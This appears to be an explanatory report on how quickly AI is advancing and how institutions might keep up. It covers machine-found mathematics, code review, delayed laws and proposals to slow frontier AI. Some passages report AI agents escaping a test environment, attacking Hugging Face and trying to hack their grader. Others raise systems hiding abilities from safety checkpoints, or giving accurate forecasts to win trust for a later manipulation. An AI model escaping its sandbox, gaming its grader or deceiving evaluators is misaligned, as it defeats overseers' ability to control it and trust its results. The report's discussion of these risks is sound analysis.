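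The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, is less likely to stop working as systems improve. It combines the results of many tests into one score, so it can continue as long as somebody writes harder tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and anyone can plot the trend from published data, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning. A hospital manager could correctly predict a 14-point rise and still not know whether next year's systems will be able to run her appointments desk. METR's measure, in hours, is easier to interpret, but its tasks all come from software engineering and research.

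Forecasting tournaments test whether people can predict events from trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025.

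One surprise is weak evidence, because events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. But in 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the typical expert was again substantially underestimating progress. Since most forecasters share this error, adding more of them would not correct it. Forecasting more often might, because an underestimate of a steady trend would have less time to grow before the next revision.

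### Learning from AlphaZero

In March 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took this move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had, and asked whether people could learn such knowledge. They used AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any person by playing only against itself.

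They looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, a large gap at that level of play, and collected positions where the versions preferred different moves.
2. They searched the numbers inside the neural network for simple patterns that corresponded to AlphaZero's plans in those positions.
3. They kept a pattern only if another AI agent, which did not yet know it, could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves.
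4. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and discarded patterns that the human games explained equally well. This removed 27% of the remaining patterns.

Four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

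| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the enemy king and made it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing the answer, the grandmaster could explain what the detour achieved. The grandmaster had solved none of the four practice puzzles on this idea, and then solved two of the four new ones.

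The results support Hanson's view that a greater mind's concepts can be explained to people. Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. The new puzzles may also have happened to be easier.

The selection favoured ideas that people could learn, because the researchers discarded any idea they could not teach to another machine. Their method also found only ideas that the network stores in a fairly simple form. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it cannot show how much they are unable to learn.

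One grandmaster did not learn an idea that involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle but missed it in a new one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the idea may be inherently difficult or may need more examples. They had also given the players a fixed amount of time, and thought that unlimited time might have produced deeper insight. The failure could therefore have come from a limit on comprehension or on time, and only a longer course could show which.

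AlphaZero appeared in 2017, and six years later researchers had taught only a handful of its ideas to four exceptional players. Teaching this slowly works in chess because the rules stay the same, so an idea from 2017 is still worth learning. In a field where the leading systems change every few months, people might finish learning one system's ideas long after a better system had replaced it.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

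Mathematics is a harder test, because since 2026 machines have produced results that matter to the experts who try to read them. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results in August. By then, according to OpenAI, the disproof had "already inspired further developments". If so, mathematicians had understood it well enough to build on it within about three months.

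On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service.

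Mathematicians now had hundreds of results to absorb, compared with one in May. The difference does not measure how much faster the model had become, since OpenAI chose when to publish and how much. If a specialist needed two weeks to read each manuscript carefully, reading them all once would take about 28 years of work. Three hundred specialists could finish in five weeks if the manuscripts suited their expertise, but only a few people in the world may be qualified to judge some of them.

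Readers quickly found mistakes in the 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

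Computers can do much of the checking. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 instead of a negative number. A person who forgets this can write down the wrong theorem, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

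Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof. A few careful people could therefore establish that hundreds of results are correct without understanding why. That might satisfy an engineer who needs only the result, but mathematicians usually want the reason as well, because a method that solves one problem often helps with the next.

A computer-checked proof can differ from the proof people read, as happened with OpenAI's most famous result. In September the company published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint reports that the model took 88 hours to develop the solution and that translating and verifying it took another 17. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the proof in Lean, a language for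 computer-checked proofs, does not correspond to the proof in the paper.

*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen believes the Lean version solves the problem and that OpenAI accepts its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but anyone who read the paper to learn why the Lean proof works was studying the wrong argument.

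Many of the October manuscripts were also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better.

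These complaints are mostly about the writing, so they are weak evidence that machine mathematics has exceeded human comprehension. A student's correct proof can also be unreadable, and a patient colleague can usually rewrite it. OpenAI had a person edit one of its most important manuscripts for readability and published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. If experts still could not follow a proof after a clear explanation and months of study, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit on comprehension. So far, shortages of time, qualified readers and clear writing are enough to explain the difficulty.

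On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and arranged for outside scientists to help examine two of them. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that certain yes-or-no puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger, whatever the method, and hundreds of papers had relied on it. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the disproof. At their request, OpenAI published the argument together with a Lean version.

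If the disproof holds, a programmer could use the new algorithm without knowing why it works. The algorithm might make little practical difference, since a method can run in less than exponential time and still be far too slow to use. But researchers whose theorems assumed the hypothesis would have to work out which ones survive, and they cannot use Lean for this unless somebody has written those theorems in Lean as well.

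Another of the results concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists tried to verify it. At ten pages a day, one reading would take almost four months, so people outside the committee will probably hear whether the proof is right long before many of them understand it.

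### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

A software company has to decide every day whether to use the code it produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within twelve months. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews first. The study covers 196,212 of these by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

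The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI was not the only possible cause, so He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%. The added changes were larger than earlier ones, and a greater share of them were new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

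The number of people reviewing pull requests grew only 1.5-fold, while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code, because there were now about 310 pull requests for every 100 before. The number that nobody had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a person's written comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before.

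The main limit was the number of reviewers and the time they had. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved the rest without comment. The company would have needed about twice as many reviewers to comment on the same share of the work as before. He and colleagues found no sign that the code was too hard for the reviewers to understand. Among changes of the same size, people were as likely to review those written with AI as any others, and did not send them back for more rounds of revision. Those changes did take about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

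Quality did not obviously fall with less human review. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed about the same or fell slightly. People followed less of what was happening without their plans visibly failing, much as Chislenko described in 1998. But this measure does not count bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change in three years. An engineer who has to repair a system in an emergency may find that no colleague has ever understood it.

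The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which doubled as intended. Managers who watched only that number would not have learned that people were reading a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the increase in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

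### Noticing the effects

Most firms have changed much less. The share of US firms that use AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows fourfold in eight months. This contrast supports people such as Max More, who expected slow institutions to soften the effects of fast technology. People who work at the other 78% of firms may have noticed no discontinuity.

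A similar lag appeared within the company that He and colleagues studied. Starting to use AI was associated with a 44% rise in a developer's output in code repositories created since 2022 and a 12% rise in older ones, though the smaller rise could have been chance. Newer code also tends to use more modern tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Since many banks and governments depend on decades-old software, they may benefit later than young companies.

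However, the Census question doesn't measure how heavily a firm uses AI. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI writes most of the firm's software. At the company in the study, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, but a yes-or-no question would have recorded no change. Slow adoption figures are therefore good evidence that many firms have barely started using AI, but little evidence of how quickly the firms that have started are changing.

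People who use the technology every day can misjudge its effects too. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

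The programmers understood their own code well and had plenty of time to consider the question, but they had no comparison with the same work done without AI. A better measurement supplied that comparison, which adding reviewers would not have done. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to programmers working on large projects they already knew. He and colleagues found that the gains from AI took months of use to build up, so a short trial may miss later benefits. A manager who relies on employees' impressions could therefore assume a gain before it has happened, then fail to notice when it does.

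## Planning when change outpaces decisions, 2003 to 2026

Governments and companies must make decisions even when they have lost track of a technology and cannot forecast it well. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) observed that a long history of failed forecasts had led people to think it pointless to plan for a distant future they could not predict. The three worked at RAND, an American policy research institute. They thought planners should ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, which does not require a forecast, instead of asking what the long-term future would bring.

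### Plans that do not depend on a forecast

Lempert and his colleagues call uncertainty "deep" when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces affect one another, how likely each possibility is, or how good or bad each outcome would be. The debate about the singularity involves all three. Hanson and Vinge disagreed about what makes growth speed up, nobody had reliable probabilities for a hard takeoff, and Kurzweil looked forward to a merger with machines that others would refuse.

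Their method, robust decision making, looks for a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan for the likeliest one. It works roughly as follows:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list the actions open to them, the uncertainties they cannot control and the measures by which they would judge success.
2. A computer model connects these and generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one possible plan.
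3. Analysts study maps of the results and propose a plan that seems to do well almost everywhere.
4. They use the computer to search for futures in which the plan fails, then improve the plan and search again.
5. They ask people to imagine surprises and test the plan against those too.
6. They describe the futures in which the plan would still fail, so that decision makers know what they are betting on.

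Lempert and his colleagues tried this on economic development and the environment in the twenty-first century. No fixed policy was robust. The most promising plan set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. It did well in a wide range of futures when judged by four different sets of values. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls such a cost limit a "safety valve". It is an example of a signpost, a measurement that planners choose in advance to trigger a change of policy when it reaches a certain level.

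An invented example shows why such a plan can be attractive. A ministry has to design training courses without knowing how fast AI will change office work. It scores each plan out of ten in each possible future. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its score falls below the best plan's score in that future.

| Plan | Slow change | Fast change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year courses | 10 | 2 | 6 |
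| Three-month courses | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| One-year stages, revised after each stage | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The one-year stages are never the best choice, but they always score close to it, and the ministry can choose them without deciding how likely fast change is. If change turns out to be slow, they score two points below the best choice.

If we add a future in which AI takes over all office work within weeks and every plan scores 1, the regrets in that future are all zero, so the last column stays the same even though every plan has failed. A plan can therefore be robust compared with the alternatives and still be useless. The method also tests only futures that somebody has thought of. Vinge could object that nobody can put a superhuman mind into the model. Still, the three scenarios he listed for planning in the 1998 debate (no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff) would be a reasonable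 start.

A more serious weakness is that an adaptive plan relies on people being able to revise it later. Yearly revisions suit economies and ecosystems, which usually change little in a year. They would be far too slow for an economy that doubled every month, and useless after Kokotajlo's point of no return. Robust decision making is therefore a good answer to the claim that planning requires prediction, but it does not help people who cannot respond in time.

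### How much can change before a law takes effect

The dates of an Illinois law illustrate the problem of response time. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. California and New York already had laws on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Developers of these systems must undergo an audit each year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

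The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, about 18 months after the signing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections among the duties that begin earlier, on 1 January 2027, about six months after the signing. As an illustration, not a forecast, the table calculates 2^(T/D) for both delays (T), using the three doubling times (D) that METR and others have estimated for the length of task AI can complete.

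| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 89 days | 4 times | 70 times |

Suppose the best system at the signing could complete tasks that take people 16 hours, and that this length doubled every four months. The disclosure rules would begin when systems could do about a week of human work, and the audits when they could do about nine weeks. An auditor who had learned to check tasks that take a person two working days would need quite different methods.

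The 18 months also exclude the time legislators took to notice the problem and agree on a bill. The auditors will return only once a year, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time.

These numbers make the law look more hopeless than it is. A 23-fold increase in task length does not mean 23 times the danger. The audit requirement also covers whatever models a company has in 2028, so it does not become obsolete as models improve, though a particular test might. The delay also lets developers build up their compliance programmes, as Skadden points out, and gives auditors time to hire and train people, so an audit after only six months might be timely but find very little.

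The European Union has lengthened its response time. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and companies were due to meet most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The first delay is 16 months, long enough for a quantity that doubles every seven months to grow about fivefold and for one that doubles every four months to grow 16-fold.

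How much the delay matters depends on what the rule is for. An employer's software can treat applicants unfairly whether it can work alone for an hour or a month, so a rule against unfair screening will still make sense in 2027, although it will not protect applicants the software rejects before then. But a rule meant to stop machines from escaping human control would be worthless if it took effect after they had escaped.

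### Preparing before the change

Institutions that cannot respond quickly enough can do some of the work beforehand. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Hard-to-reverse decisions would then come "in rapid succession", including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally.

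MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They expect this even without machines that improve themselves in a runaway loop, and even if developers soon stop increasing computing power and algorithms improve more slowly than before. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, estimates that the amount of thinking done by AI grows more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, AI labour that started at a thousandth of human research would match it in about two years and four months. More's 1998 objection about waiting for experiments still applies.

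A century of change in a decade is ten times the old pace, so a government would face forty years' worth of change in a four-year term. The paper discusses this under the heading "Asymmetric acceleration". Nobody would be at a disadvantage if human decisions sped up equally, but people would still need sleep, and voters would still need months to hear an argument and decide. Lempert and his colleagues mention that American officials in the Cuban Missile Crisis tested plans by asking one another "what if". At ten times the pace, those officials would have had about 31 hours instead of 13 days.

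MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems, even if machines capable of causing the problems will also be capable of solving them. Some decisions, such as one about an AI-designed weapon, may come up before AI is good enough to help. People also cannot wait for a superhuman machine to tell them who should control the first one, because somebody will already control it by then. Other decisions become harder once people know who benefits. For example, countries can agree on rules for sharing resources in space more easily before one country has the rockets and robots to take most of those resources.

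People can prepare early without deciding whether the transition will be a discontinuity. They need only assume that they will have less time later than they have now, and that today's choices can affect the result. The second assumption was Bostrom's point about steering. Of the usual responses, only early preparation would still work in a hard takeoff, because nobody would have to do anything new during the takeoff.

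If the acceleration never comes, the preparations are mostly wasted effort, but that can be an acceptable loss. Suppose negotiating a treaty takes one unit of resources and would reduce a loss of 100 units by a fifth. The treaty is worth negotiating if the chance of the event that causes the loss is above 5%. But early rules can do harm, because people write them when they know least. A law on digital minds passed in 2027 might protect the wrong systems for decades. Agreeing early on who will decide, with what information and how soon, is less likely to go wrong than agreeing early on the decision itself.

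### Slowing the change to a rate people can follow

Stretching the doubling time from four months to a year would reduce the growth during an 18-month response from 23-fold to 2.8-fold. Cutting the response to six months would have the same effect. If a government cannot respond that quickly, it may be worth asking whether developers could work at a third of their current speed.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), they did so because of intense competition combined with the faster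 progress that automated research would bring. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

They asked for tools first because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Carrying on lets a company overtake a rival that slows down and keep up with one that doesn't, so each carries on even if both would prefer that both slow down. If companies could reliably check on their rivals, each could slow down on condition that the others did.

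Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had signed the statement, and in September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, because AI's growing ability to build its own successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing power.

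That period ends between March and September 2027, before the Illinois audits begin. Amodei thought that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Even one extra year would move the danger to 2028, after the first audits are due. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with access much like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first immediately.

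Amodei also suggested what NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes as checkpoints. A model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance further until its developer had evidence that it was safe in specific ways. Robust decision making uses signposts of this kind. Unlike a fixed date such as 1 January 2028, a checkpoint comes sooner if AI improves faster. It only works if the tests can detect the dangerous ability, and a system that could hide its abilities might pass.

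### The waiting period

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said it might increase. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and said this had helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues. Earlier that month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they otherwise would.

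Ord showed that growth can reach infinity at a finite date, as in a mathematical singularity, only if the time between generations falls towards zero. If every new model has to wait at least 14 days before it contributes to the next, that time cannot fall below 14 days, so infinitely many generations cannot fit into any finite period.

The limit could still allow changes far too fast for people. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait four. If each generation doubled some ability and needed no time beyond the wait, in a year the ability would grow about 67 million-fold with the 14-day wait, 64-fold with the 60-day wait and 16-fold with the 90-day wait. At present each generation takes months, so a 14-day wait hardly slows development and would matter only once machines did nearly all the work. The rule also does not limit how much each model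 can improve on the last, and a developer could keep using its older model during the wait.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This would limit how capable AI becomes rather than how fast it improves. A cap makes sense if the danger lies in passing a threshold, as it did for the fish in Kurzweil's lake. But somebody would have to measure how far a machine exceeded people, and METR already has trouble measuring systems that can complete two days of human work.

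### Objections to slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. This example shows that a company can hold back a model without a treaty. It is less convincing as an answer to the prisoner's dilemma, because Meta's delay gives its rivals no reason to delay their own models.

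Governments objected on grounds of national power. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese objection has some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Each government's refusal makes the other's more reasonable, as with the companies. But Amodei notes that an accord the White House signed with the companies in September supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praised the US government for setting up a line to China for reporting AI incidents.

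Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This might prevent misuse, but it could turn a smooth change into an abrupt one for everyone outside the companies. If an AI ability doubles every four months and a company releases nothing for a year, its researchers see three doublings while the public sees an eightfold improvement in one day. A company could avoid this by releasing the improvements in stages.

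Others thought Amodei had not gone far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of Amodei's principles but doubted that they had "teeth". He thought a determined company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also wrote that the companies had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the most practical part of the plan, on which the others depend, is already weaker than it sounded.

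Amodei treats the transition as a smooth curve rather than a jump. He told CBS News that AI was developing at an "exponential" rate, which he called a warning sign. Developers can try to flatten such a curve. If he is wrong and the danger appears suddenly at some threshold, a slower approach gives people longer to prepare but does not soften the jump. If full speed would have been safe, slowing down delays AI's benefits. Amodei knows the harm such delays can do, as he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

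### Letting AI help people keep up

The remaining policy is to leave the pace of change alone and use machines to respond faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse list much better collective decision-making as one of the opportunities of an intelligence explosion, and Amodei expects well-directed AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Lempert and his colleagues had a modest version of this idea in 2003. Their software, which they called "a prosthesis for the imagination", tested plans that people proposed.

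AI can speed up only part of a political decision. Suppose that analysis and drafting take 6 of the 18 months between a decision and its effect, and that AI reduces them to almost nothing. Hearings, votes, hiring and training still take the other 12 months. Something that doubles every four months would still grow 8-fold before the response took effect, down from 23-fold.

The harder problem is that people would rely on advice they could not check. Anybody could read the equations behind a result in the 2003 method, but a planner cannot do this with a large neural network. The system's explanation may also not be the real reason for its answer.

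However, some advice is much easier to check than to produce. If a machine searches ten million scenarios and finds one in which a flood barrier fails, an engineer can examine that scenario without trusting the search. But if it reports that no such scenario exists, she has to trust that the search was thorough. Machines are therefore safer for finding flaws in a plan than for guaranteeing that it has none. A planner who uses them to find flaws still makes the decision, and learns about dangers that nobody on the staff had imagined.

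Asking several machines helps less than it seems to. If each of three advisers is right 95% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 95% of the time when they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. Planners also cannot assume that a machine will not interfere with the check. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to gain access to the grader itself, so a high score would not have been evidence of good work.

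A planner can also ask for predictions that can be checked soon. Suppose a machine advises a city not to build a flood barrier because a far cheaper material will be available in five years. The city cannot check this now, but it can ask what should happen within a year if the advice is right, keep the site free, and see after a year whether it happened. The method fails if the machine gives accurate short-term forecasts in order to be trusted on a more important one, or if a flood comes while the city is waiting.

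People who depend on AI in this way are assuming that the transition will stay continuous for anyone with good enough help. If change turns out to be slow, they lose little apart from some practice at doing their own analysis. If the help is unreliable, they may not find out until a plan fails, because following bad but fluent advice feels much like keeping up. The risk is greatest for the hard-to-reverse decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. A city that has followed AI advice on a thousand bus timetables can judge that advice by its results, but it has no such record for giving away control of its police, which it can do only once.
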